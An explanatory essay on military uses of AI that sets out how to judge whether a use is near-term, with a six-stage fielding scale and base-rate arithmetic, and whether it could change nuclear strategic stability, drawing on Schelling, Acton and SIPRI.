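# Which military uses of AI are near-term, which could change strategic stability, and how to tell them apart

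## Military AI and strategic stability: the two questions

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for jobs people once thought needed a human mind, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or steering an uncrewed aircraft. Armed forces already use a good deal of it, in offices and depots as well as in war zones. Most of it affects how well they fight or how much they spend. A smaller part could affect whether countries with nuclear weapons feel safe enough to hold their fire in a crisis, a condition strategists call strategic stability. Anyone judging a military use of AI therefore needs to answer two questions: how soon will armed forces have it, and how much could it change strategic stability? Davis (2019) asked much the same questions in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*.

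### The software

Machine learning is software that derives its behaviour from data instead of from handwritten rules. A programmer writing rules to find tanks in photographs might specify that an object with tracks and a turret is a tank. With machine learning, people mark the tanks in thousands of photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the marks. The program can then label new photographs, often with a level of confidence. The US military's Project Maven, which began in 2017, set out to analyse drone video this way. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that machine learning systems are often unreliable when they have too little training data or face conditions unlike those they were trained in, and there is no large archive of data from real nuclear attacks to train them on.

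A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on enormous quantities of text so that it can continue, summarise or answer text a user gives it. Earlier models mostly did one job each. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) says users can customise the newer general-purpose models, of which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known, for many jobs, including military ones. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China, for instance, used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations.

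Autonomy is the degree to which a machine acts without a person directing it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz distinguishes automatic devices, such as an explosive on a tripwire, from automated systems, which run through several pre-programmed steps, and autonomous systems, which have some latitude in how they reach a goal. An uncrewed boat that patrols a strait and picks its own course around other ships is doing a military task autonomously, even if it is unarmed. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and refers to a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Autonomy also doesn't require machine learning, since software made entirely of handwritten rules can steer a vehicle. Nor does machine learning make a system autonomous, as a sophisticated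 image classifier may only give an analyst a list.

### From sensor to strike

Much of the argument about military AI concerns what American forces call the kill chain: find a target with a sensor, identify, track, decide, attack and assess the damage. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the next century it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

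Suppose an army is hunting a truck that carries a missile. To find it, the army can use image-recognition software, which searches satellite pictures far faster than analysts can and flags the few that show something truck-shaped near a road. A classifier can then help identify the object as a missile launcher, a fuel tanker or an inflatable decoy by comparing it with known examples, perhaps combining a photograph with a radar image or an intercepted radio signal. When the truck moves, the army has to track it by joining scattered sightings from different sensors into one path, a matching problem that suits machine learning.

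At the deciding step, a commander chooses whether to attack and with what. AI is used here in decision-support systems, which sort information or propose options while a person formally decides. During the attack, software can guide the weapon and recognise the target over the last few kilometres, even after an enemy has jammed the radio link. An autonomous weapon combines the deciding and attacking steps. Software can then help assess the result by comparing images from before and after the strike.

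Speeding up one link may achieve little if the others stay slow. If the truck moves every half hour and approval for a strike takes an hour, software that finds the truck in one minute instead of ten doesn't make it easier to hit, because it will still have moved before the strike is approved. Many military uses of AI are also outside the chain, such as supply planning and watching for incoming missiles.

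### Two nuclear powers

If two countries, North and South, each have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, the safety of the standoff depends on what each could still do after the other struck first. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to nuclear strategy. In Schelling (1980), *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the balance is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce is an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities or economy. If North gets better at counterforce, South's second-strike capability weakens.

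In one of Schelling's examples, South judges that it needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile North fires has an even chance of destroying one of South's. If South has 200 missiles, North must fire a little over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If South has 400, North must fire more than 800, about two for each of South's. If South has 800, North must fire more than 2,400.

Those sums assume that North knows where everything is. Change that assumption and the arithmetic looks quite different. Let South have 400 missiles, 200 of them on mobile launchers or submarines that North cannot find. Now no number of missiles aimed at known positions will bring South below 200 survivors, and North has no disarming strike at all. If better surveillance then exposes 150 of the hidden missiles, North has 350 known targets. Three shots at each, 1,050 in total, would leave about 44 of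 them, and with the 50 still in hiding South would be down to roughly 94. A disarming strike has gone from impossible to merely very expensive, and North has not improved a single warhead. (The example is a toy, and it ignores warning, decoys and the launchers driving away. It does show why strategists care so much about finding things.)

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no major power feels pressed to start or escalate a war for fear of being struck first. Crisis stability is the part of it that concerns confrontations. Schelling illustrated its absence with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot first because they think the other is about to shoot.

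A simple version of his mathematics shows how much fear it takes. Let peace be worth 1 to North, a successful surprise attack h, and suffering one −h, with 0 if both attack at once. Let p be the chance that South will attack come what may, through irrationality or a mistake. If North attacks, it can expect h(1 − p). If it waits, it can expect (1 − p) − hp. Waiting is better as long as

p < 1 − h.

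When surprise is worth half as much as peace (h = 0.5), North is better off not attacking unless the chance that South will attack is above 50 per cent. When h is 0.9, North is better off attacking once that chance is above 10 per cent, and South, seeing this, has reason to attack too. So anything that makes a first strike more effective lowers the level of fear at which two countries that don't want war can go to war anyway. Nobody can measure h for a real government, so the formula is useful only for showing the direction of this effect.

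In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, adds three corrections that matter for AI. First, stability depends on whether a government *perceives* an incentive to strike first, so a tracking system that works badly could still do harm if the other side believes it works. Second, non-nuclear weapons also affect stability, because precise conventional missiles might destroy nuclear forces. Third, Acton thinks a frightened government is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons, in the hope of scaring its opponent into backing down, than to launch its whole arsenal.

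Arms-race stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns pressure to build more or different forces in peacetime. Acton treats this pressure as the result of the same fear over a longer period. A government that doubts its forces would survive an attack can fire them or raise their alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, and build new submarines and launchers within years. Acton's example of moving weapons is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, apparently partly because he had learned that the Americans had studied a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis.

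One part of stability can improve while the other worsens. In the missile example above, South's growth from 200 missiles to 400 is typical of an arms race, but it also makes South about four times as hard to disarm. Schelling also concluded that an arms race does not necessarily make a standoff less stable.

### How broad is "strategic"?

Scholars have never agreed on a clear definition of strategic stability, as the historian Gavin (2026) finds in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay that revisits Schelling's work. Edward Warner, an American arms-control official, identified three usages, according to Acton. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A wider one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the widest is peaceful and harmonious relations in general. Governments switch between these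 usages. American documents mostly keep to the narrow sense, while Russian officials have also included the balance of conventional forces.

Acton argues for the narrow sense of stability, and defines it even more narrowly than Warner does, because people who mean different things by the word will argue past each other about missile defence or anything else. Critics reply that wars have political causes, and that a concept built on the fear of surprise attack explains few wars. Acton accepts that wars have political causes but denies that this undermines the concept, because once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is still much better if nobody feels pushed to fire first.

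In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) starts from the same narrow definition, no pressure to strike first, and then adopts a broader working definition, in which countries perceive a stable balance of power and so see no need to start or escalate a war unless they deliberately choose one. The choice of definition affects which military uses of AI count as changing strategic stability. If cheap drones let one major power defeat another's army in a border war but left both sides' nuclear weapons untouched, this would plainly count under the broad definition but might hardly count under the narrow one.

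A workable criterion has to cover both readings, since both are in use. A military use of AI is strategically consequential if it could change a major power's ability to retaliate, its incentive to strike first or escalate, or the balance of power. Anyone who calls a use consequential should say which of these it would change, because a shift in the balance of power is a very different problem from a threat to a country's submarines.

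"Consequential" also leaves open whether the change is for the better, and even whether a government wants stability. Gavin points out that Schelling advised President Kennedy in 1961, at about the time Schelling was writing on arms control, to treat any use of nuclear weapons over Berlin as a way to raise the shared risk until Moscow gave way.

### The thing to judge is a use

Horowitz explains in a 2018 article why there is no good answer to whether AI as such is stabilising: AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. It is an enabling technology, one that goes into many other things and has no single purpose of its own. For example, tagging objects in an image is much the same task whether the image is a holiday snapshot or a frame of drone video.

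Even a technology much more specific than AI can either strengthen or weaken stability. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005), an essay from 1960, gives the example of reconnaissance satellites. The same satellite could deter an attacker if it is mainly used to warn a country that an attack is coming, or help to start a war if it is mainly used to show the attacker where to aim.

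Military AI has to be judged one use at a time, where a use is one system doing one task against one kind of object. Image recognition is too broad a category to judge. Searching satellite pictures for tanks is one use of it, and searching them for mobile nuclear launchers is another. The code may be nearly identical, but another country's ability to retaliate depends on the result only in the second case.

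### Two separate scales

A military use of AI is near-term if it is already in operation or likely to be in service within about three years, which depends on engineering, money and military organisation. Whether it is strategically consequential depends on what it would do to a rival's forces and fears. The two questions need separate tests because neither answer determines the other, though people often talk as if near-term uses were all routine and the dangerous ones all lay in the future. The combinations below are examples to orient the reader before any argument about them.

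| | Unlikely to change strategic stability | Could change strategic stability |
|---|---|---|
| **Near-term** | Forecasting which truck parts will fail | Searching satellite images for mobile nuclear launchers |
| **Further off** | A robot surgeon working unaided in a field hospital | Continuous tracking of an opponent's ballistic missile submarines |

A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying hidden, which is why tracking it belongs in the right column. If a navy learned to follow such submarines continuously, that use would move up a row when it entered service but stay in the same column. A use can move from left to right through a change of target alone, as when an armed force takes software it bought to count tanks and points it at the roads where another country's nuclear launchers drive.

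## How to judge whether a use is near-term

An analyst can judge whether a military use of AI is near-term, meaning already in service or likely to be within about three years, by describing the use exactly, finding out how far it has progressed towards service, asking whether the task suits machine learning, and asking whether its test results are likely to hold up in war. If soldiers are already using a system, the first two steps are enough to show that it is near-term, because an armed force can field software that works badly. The last two steps help to judge whether other uses are near-term and how useful a fielded system is.

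### Describe the use in one sentence

The sentence describing a use needs to name a task, an object, a setting and a human role. For example, an intelligence unit uses image recognition to flag possible mobile missile launchers in daytime satellite pictures of a rival's forests, and an analyst examines every flag before anyone acts on it. If the unit were looking for tanks, it would have far more training pictures. If it worked at night, it would need radar images, which look very different from photographs. Without the analyst, the software would have to be much more accurate. Each change could make the use practical years earlier or later, so nobody can give a single date for "AI for targeting".

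A system's name can also be too broad to show which uses are near-term. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's best-known AI software, as a platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence. Someone who knows only that Maven is in service can't tell which of those jobs it does every day. The term "predictive AI" also covers uses at different stages of development. Mishra and colleagues treat software that forecasts real battles with extreme precision as hypothetical, but note that prototypes of such models can already help in wargames.

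### Place it on a scale of fielding

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) grades 26 military systems as in development, demonstrated or deployed. A six-stage scale is more precise.

| Stage | What has happened | Public evidence that proves it | Evidence that misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paper** | Someone has described the use | A doctrine document, research article or patent | An artist's impression or concept film |
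| **Demonstration** | The system has done the task under arranged conditions | Outsiders watched it do this task and know what the organisers arranged | A parade, a vendor's video |
| **Prototype** | Troops are trying it out | A named unit, trial dates, results that include failures | Accuracy in a laboratory |
| **Funded programme** | A government is paying to buy and support it | Money spent, a programme office, a delivery schedule | A contract's ceiling |
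| **Operational use** | Forces use it on real missions | Wreckage, matching accounts from users and opponents | Delivery of the vehicle that carries the software |
| **Routine use at scale** | Many units depend on it | Training courses, repeat orders, maintenance budgets | A count of user accounts |

Parades, contract ceilings and vendors' claims are weak evidence that a use is near-term. A parade shows that a drone exists and fits on a lorry, but not whether its software recognises anything. A contract ceiling is the most a government may order under an agreement, so a contract with a ceiling of $500 million and orders of $5 million is so far a $5 million programme. Vendors' claims are weak evidence because there is often nothing to check them against. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that without agreed measures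 even an honest company cannot prove what its product does beyond marketing and demonstrations.

The easiest mistake is to treat a vehicle's deployment as evidence that a particular AI use is deployed too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the THeMIS, an Estonian ground robot, as deployed, and it has been used in combat in Ukraine. But they describe its AI as autonomous navigation and "potentially targeting", so the evidence for AI targeting is much weaker than the evidence that the robot is in use.

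Uses don't have to go through the stages in order. Kuntz (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and War* that when Russian jamming cut the link between Ukrainian operators and their explosive drones, the Ukrainians responded partly by adding image recognition so that the drone could identify the target itself. An army at war can take a use from workshop to front line without a peacetime-style programme. A use can also return to an earlier stage if the enemy finds a countermeasure and the developers have to start again.

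How soon a use will enter operation depends mainly on what remains to be built. A use already in operation is near-term by definition, and a funded programme with prototypes that soldiers are already using usually is too. At earlier stages, software that runs on existing computers and uses data from existing sensors may need only months. Uses that need new hardware take longer, and three years is a short time in shipbuilding. China's undersea sensor network, for example, needs hardware on the seabed before any algorithm can help.

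### Ask whether the task suits machine learning

The standard argument is from *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. They argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction depends on. Commercial firms often have both, but armed forces in a war may have neither.

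*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blur in a photograph is a truck. Judgement means specifying what is worth having and how bad each mistake would be. As prediction gets easier, organisations need more judgement, because somebody has to decide what to do with the predictions. A machine can take over the whole decision if that person can settle the matter in advance ("reorder the part when the chance of failure passes 20 per cent"), but not if the answer depends on the details of each case.

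The essay sorts tasks by how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgement is. Logistics and administration have plenty of data and fairly clear goals, which makes them good candidates for automation. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but difficult judgements, so people and machines have to share the work. Strategy and command have poor data and difficult judgements, so they stay with people. Tasks with a clear goal but poor data are the awkward case. "Hit the launchers" is easy to write into a program, which makes automation tempting, but with poor data the program will hit the wrong things. An opponent can also push a task into this category by changing its own behaviour. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) extends the argument from data to institutions, since commercial AI relies on conditions that may not exist in war.

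All this predates the language models of 2025 and 2026 and the agents built on them. Both have widened the range of suitable tasks. A general-purpose model has already learned a great deal from its training text, so a headquarters that wants to summarise reports or draft movement orders no longer has to collect thousands of labelled examples first. The model also accepts goals in ordinary language. An officer can write "avoid villages where possible" without assigning a number to every village, and the model can apply the instruction to cases nobody listed. Agents are programs that use a language model and other software to carry out a task in many steps. They extend these abilities from single answers to whole jobs, especially in programming, where a test can immediately show whether the code works.

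Models trained on public text and pictures have helped less with recognising rare physical objects. Those sources contain very little about how a particular rival's launcher looks on radar under a camouflage net, and general knowledge is a poor substitute. Better models also do not remove the need for judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. A model can give a fluent answer about how many civilian deaths a target is worth, but a government still has to decide whether to adopt it.

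Another test is whether people can tell if the output is good. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, contrasts a machine's identification of an object, which people can in principle verify and use to retrain the model, with a plan or a prediction, for which the usual grounds for trust help least. In June 2025, Kuntz advised the Pentagon to keep generative AI (models that produce text or images) out of networks that pick targets and fire, because nobody could predict how often it would be wrong. He accepted it as an aid to intelligence analysts who know the risk. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the advice needs checking against current ones, but it is still worth asking of any proposed use whether anyone knows the error rate on that task.

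Language models will probably spread fastest through office work, software and the drafting of plans, and some will probably be in routine use before anybody has measured whether they improve the plans.

### Ask whether the test results will carry over to war

Kuntz distinguishes accuracy from robustness. A recogniser is accurate if it picks out the enemy's tanks, and only those, in a particular battle. It is robust if it would still work in a future operation that nobody can yet describe in full. A forecast needs evidence of robustness, which a test doesn't provide because it measures only accuracy.

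Her examples show how a system that works on peacetime data can fail in war. If analysts train a recogniser on pictures of Russian army exercises held in winter, when the trees are bare, it may become useless in a spring invasion, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are better camouflaged. Even if it still finds Russian tanks perfectly, both sides may be driving them, and it can't tell whose they are. Deception is worse, because the opponent chooses the moment. An opponent could program its missiles to swerve right in every peacetime flight, so that the other side's defensive software learns to expect it, and then have them swerve left on the first day of the war.

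Scarce data make these failures more likely. An armed force may have a vast archive of overhead images but hardly any from other angles, because nobody needed them before. In a 2020 essay for Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, the researcher and former navy pilot Missy Cummings showed that an algorithm that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal poses mistook vehicles in odd poses for a punching bag, a parachute or a bobsled. Adding more varied training data helps, but testing in only one place can undo the benefit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Its developers keep adjusting it until the European results look good, and its performance in the tropics gets worse without anyone noticing.

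Kuntz is more optimistic about recognisers trained on data from several kinds of sensor. Something that looks like a Russian tank, contains the same metals and gives off the same heat probably is a Russian tank, so such a recogniser should cope better with change than one trained only on photographs.

Her main complaint is that the Pentagon cannot tell which cases are which. She found no sign of department-wide measures for predicting how algorithms would perform, although some individual programmes have excellent ones. The Department of Defense (2025) did issue a guidebook that February on testing AI-enabled systems, which covers how to generalise from particular tests and urges testers to join projects early. CSIS says the Pentagon's guidelines still lack a working collection of tests built around military tasks. In a search of research papers, it found that the number of studies testing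 language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and those mostly covered text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. CSIS wants more "uplift" studies, in which people do the same task with and without the AI. A good uplift study, run under jamming and against people trying to fool the system, would be better evidence than any accuracy score.

The Pentagon has shrunk the office that independently assesses weapons, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which reports a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active projects in a fast-track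 route for prototypes and early fielding. A new American system may well reach troops sooner as a result, but its arrival will be weaker evidence that it works.

### Rare objects and false alarms

Even a recogniser whose test results carry over perfectly can disappoint, because of the base rate: how common the thing sought is among everything examined. Suppose software examines 1,000,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. That gives

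- 100 × 0.90 = 90 hits
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

Of 10,089 flags, 90 are right, or about 0.9 per cent. In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of real targets found and f the share of other objects wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the share of flags that are right depends far more on the false-alarm rate, f, than on the detection rate, h. In this example, raising h from 90 to 100 per cent adds ten hits, but 99 per cent of the flags are still wrong. Cutting f to 0.01 per cent instead reduces the false alarms to about 100, so nearly half the flags are right.

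The example also shows why a laboratory's accuracy figure can mislead. This recogniser labels 98.999 per cent of vehicles correctly, but a program that flags nothing would score 99.99 per cent. If a laboratory tested the same recogniser on equal numbers of launchers and lorries, about 99 per cent of its flags would be right.

A second filter helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Say a radar check, applied only to the flagged vehicles, also keeps 90 per cent of real launchers and 1 per cent of other things:

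| Filters applied | Launchers still flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recogniser only | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Plus an independent second filter | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Plus an independent third filter | about 73 | about 1 | 99% |
| First recogniser plus a second filter that half the false alarms also fool | 81 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |

Each filter loses some real launchers, so using three makes the list trustworthy but misses 27 of the 100. That is too many for an attacker who needs to destroy nearly all of them. The last row is the most worrying. A long civilian lorry whose shape fools the camera may fool the radar for the same reason, and a good decoy is designed to fool both. Kuntz warns about a similar effect in systems that combine several algorithms, where small errors that usually cancel out can all go in the same direction.

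Prior knowledge is also a filter. If intelligence suggests that 80 of the launchers are among 10,000 vehicles near certain bases, searching only there gives 72 hits and about 99 false alarms, so 42 per cent of the flags are correct even before any radar check. But a base rate learned in one place may be wrong in another. In one of Kuntz's examples, experienced soldiers label suspicious objects in the villages with the most guerrillas, and software trained on those labels then overestimates how common guerrillas are in a quiet village.

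Whether analysts can correct the software's errors depends on how many flags they must check and how much time they have. At two minutes a flag, 10,089 flags take about 336 hours of analysts' work. That is fast enough for a month-long census of launcher garrisons, and the software has spared people from looking at 99 per cent of the vehicles. It is too slow for a strike on launchers that move every few hours, unless the staff is very large. With the 181 flags left after the second filter, twelve analysts would finish in half an hour. The analysts also need something to check the flags against, such as a sharper picture or a different sensor, because people who see only the machine's label tend to accept it, which is called automation bias.

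Kuntz makes much the same distinction. Software that scans large amounts of video for possible roadside bombs can be useful with modest accuracy, because analysts review the candidates without severe time pressure. A network that must match weapons to hundreds of moving targets within minutes leaves its human supervisor little to do but agree. The same recognition software can therefore be near-term when it helps analysts search, but still some way off when its output triggers a strike.

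### Two opposite errors

Announcements can make a military use of AI seem nearer than it is. Cummings pointed out in 2020 that a country may gain simply by acting as if it has advanced military AI, since rivals could waste money trying to copy it, and that this is fairly easy to do. Companies also have an obvious motive to exaggerate. The scale of fielding helps correct for this because it requires a particular kind of evidence for each stage, however impressive the announcement.

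The other error is to dismiss a use on outdated evidence. In that same essay Cummings wrote that very few military systems in active use relied on AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, working from public information for 2019 to 2024, class 14 of their 26 examples as deployed. They apply that label generously, as the Estonian robot shows, but Cummings's statement can clearly no longer be relied on, and their own table is now two years out of date. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* emphasizes that predictions of an imminent military AI revolution have failed for decades. That record is a good reason to ask for proof, but it can't show that a particular system is not in service this year. An analyst can avoid both errors by dating every piece of evidence and, for any failure, recording which version of the software failed.

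### What secrecy hides

Public evidence on American systems became harder to get in 2026. On 30 July the Pentagon's testing office removed links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO (2026), a Washington watchdog group. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable, since software is good at combining scattered facts. But together with GAO's annual assessments, these reports were the main public source on major American weapons programmes, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. POGO has republished the old reports, so the greater loss would be future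 ones. In November the Pentagon's AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, removed most details of its leadership from its website, and Vincent could not get spokespersons to confirm who runs Maven.

A lack of public evidence is a stronger sign that a use is not in service when that use would be hard to hide. Suppose a use has an even chance of being in service, and no public trace of it has appeared. If it is an attack drone on an active front, where wreckage and footage turn up constantly, service would leave a trace perhaps nine times in ten, so the lack of one lowers the probability from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If it is software for tracking submarines, service might leave a trace only one time in five, so the probability falls only to about 44 per cent. These trace rates are guesses, but the gap between them is large enough to matter. For the most secret uses,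 a range such as "funded programme, possibly operational, as of December 2026" is more honest than a single stage.

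## How to judge whether a use could change strategic stability

To judge whether a military use of AI could change strategic stability, an analyst has to describe the steps by which that use, against a specific target, would change a major power's ability to retaliate, its incentive to strike first or escalate, or the balance of power. If nobody can describe those steps, the use probably would not change strategic stability, however good the software is.

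### Five routes to strategic effect

In June 2025 SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, published a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer on how military AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even when it isn't part of a nuclear system. They and other researchers describe ways this could happen, which fall into five groups.

- Exposing retaliatory forces. Software that helps to find mobile launchers or submarines, or helps conventional missiles to hit them, leaves the opponent with less to retaliate with.
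- Shortening decision time. If AI speeds up the fighting, leaders may react before they have checked what happened.
- Corrupting warning or command. An attacker might feed false data to software that assesses threats, or disable a network that carries orders to nuclear forces.
- Shifting the conventional balance fast. A nuclear-armed government that is losing on the battlefield may threaten or use nuclear weapons to stop the offensive. If the shift takes ten years, the government has time to rebuild its army or find allies instead.
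- Alarming a rival, whether or not the system works.

One system can affect stability through several of these routes. SIPRI divides decision-support systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen and those that recommend an action. Even a system that only describes a situation can push a leader towards escalation by how it presents the facts. Some predictions are safer to rely on than others. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land, because physics governs its flight, but it is much worse at inferring the intentions of the government that fired it. SIPRI's main worry about decision support is that people stay formally in charge but lose the time and information they need to exercise judgement.

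### Entanglement

Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled when they share sensors, networks, bases or launchers, so that an attack on one also damages the other. Acton (2018) finds that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on entangled targets in a conventional war, because destroying them would weaken the enemy's conventional operations. Some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and non-nuclear brigades, which suggests that some of their command equipment is in the same places. According to SIPRI, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles with either kind of warhead.

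Suppose North and South, the two imaginary nuclear powers, are fighting over a strait. North disables a satellite because it helps South's conventional missile defences, and North's generals think this has given them an advantage in the strait. But South also relies on that satellite for warning of a nuclear attack, so its leaders have lost part of their warning in the middle of a war and can't tell whether North is preparing a nuclear strike. They may put their nuclear forces on alert, or even use some of them for fear of losing them. That would be inadvertent escalation, since North acted deliberately but didn't foresee how South would react. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) also point to the risk to satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, especially where the two forces' warning systems are mixed.

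AI can make such attacks more tempting, because either side may believe it has made them more effective. It can also hide the danger. A program that ranks targets by their value to the enemy's conventional operations could put a shared command post at the top of its list because nothing in its data marks the post as nuclear.

Entanglement does not make escalation certain. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, according to SIPRI, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia's revised 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the "aerospace attacks" that could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

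### Six tests

Six questions help to judge whether a route leads to a real strategic effect. The first is whether the use affects what a state needs to retaliate: weapons that survive an attack, someone alive who can order a response, a network to carry the order, and warheads that get through the other side's defences. This matters because, as Schelling argued, stability depends on each side's ability to strike back. The answer depends on the country as well as the software. SIPRI expects key parts of the second-strike capabilities of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, but thinks that smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

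Defensive uses can also threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), Glenn Kent and David Thaler concluded that a superpower's nationwide missile defence generally erodes stability when it competes with the other superpower's offensive forces. If North's defence can stop 90 warheads, it would do little against a first strike of 400. But if North attacks first and leaves South with only 94 warheads, the same defence would stop nearly all of them. Better interception software could therefore make striking first more attractive.

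A use could also change strategic stability by cutting the time leaders have to decide. If a warning comes 20 minutes before impact, checking it takes 8 minutes and sending orders takes 4, the leader has 8 minutes to decide. Software that checks the warning in 3 minutes would give the leader 13. But if the attacker uses AI to plan a route around radars and the warning comes only 12 minutes before impact, an 8-minute check would leave the leader no time to decide. Any time AI adds also disappears if commanders feel they must act as fast as their software. SIPRI is especially concerned about states that can launch on warning, before incoming warheads land, as Russia and the United States can. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan already have less time because missiles between them travel only a short distance.

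It is easy to credit AI with a change that depends mainly on sensors, physics or missiles, so an analyst should check whether AI is the limiting factor. For an attack on a mobile launcher, a rough formula is

chance of destroying it = chance that a sensor sees it × chance that software recognises it × chance that the weapon arrives in time × chance that the weapon destroys it.

With invented values of 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, the chance is about 5 per cent. Perfect recognition software would raise it to only 8 per cent. If sensors saw the launcher 80 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent, the chance would be 19 per cent with the old software and 32 per cent with perfect software. So AI matters most when the other conditions already hold, for example when an armed force collects far more images than its analysts can examine. According to SIPRI, even with AI, a successful counterforce attack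 needs a great many weapons to destroy hardened and dispersed targets.

An opponent will also respond, and may be able to cancel the advantage cheaply. One maxim in Kent's memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008) is not to treat the adversary as static. If North spends $2 billion on a system to track South's launchers, and 200 decoys at $50,000 each can confuse it, South can defeat the system for $10 million. But South has to know about the weakness and act in time, since a countermeasure that takes three years would be little help in a crisis next month.

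The size and duration of an advantage are a separate matter, and Ding and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* that they vary by application. They expect advanced armed forces to have trouble keeping a large lead in image recognition for reconnaissance or in forecasting for logistics, because both build directly on open civilian research. A lead may last longer where engineers have to integrate AI into a complex weapon. This 2020 judgement depends on how much civilian research stays open. Even a short lead can be dangerous. If North gained the ability to disarm South and South took a year to catch up, that year would be very unstable. North would probably need to stay ahead for much longer to shift the balance of power without a war.

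Another test is whether rivals would react merely because they believe a capability exists. Acton argued in 2013 that perceived incentives to strike first are enough to cause instability. SIPRI thinks concern about advanced American conventional weapons probably contributed to China's nuclear build-up. Chinese planners have reason to expect those weapons to become more autonomous, and they don't have to wait for proof that the autonomy works before responding. Reassuring rivals is also difficult because satellite images can't show what an algorithm can recognise. Kent recalls that in the arms-control talks of the 1970s, officials who had to verify an agreement preferred to limit the number of missiles because they could count the silos.

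The six answers cannot sensibly be added into a score. A use that could not affect retaliation, decision time or the conventional balance will rarely matter unless it alarms a rival, though that alarm can be enough by itself. If a use could affect any of the three, bottlenecks, countermeasures and copying determine how large the effect is.

### One program, two targets

A program that flags vehicles in aerial and satellite images for an analyst could help North find South's artillery near the front, or find the mobile launchers that carry South's nuclear missiles.

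| Test | Artillery | Nuclear mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it touch what South needs to retaliate? | No, unless the guns share bases or command posts with nuclear units | Yes |
| Does it cut leaders' time? | Gun crews have less time to move, but national leaders have as long as before | Yes, if leaders fear losing launchers they don't fire |
| Is AI the limiting factor? | Often, because drones supply more video than people can watch | Only if sensors can see deep inside South and weapons can arrive before the launchers move |
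| Can South cancel it cheaply? | Partly, with nets, decoys and frequent moves | Perhaps, by the same methods, but one mistake could cost it much of its deterrent |
| Is the advantage large and lasting? | Probably not, if South can copy the software | Even a brief lead could matter if it made a disarming strike possible |
| Would South react to mere belief? | Its gunners would hide better | It might disperse launchers, raise alert levels or build more missiles |

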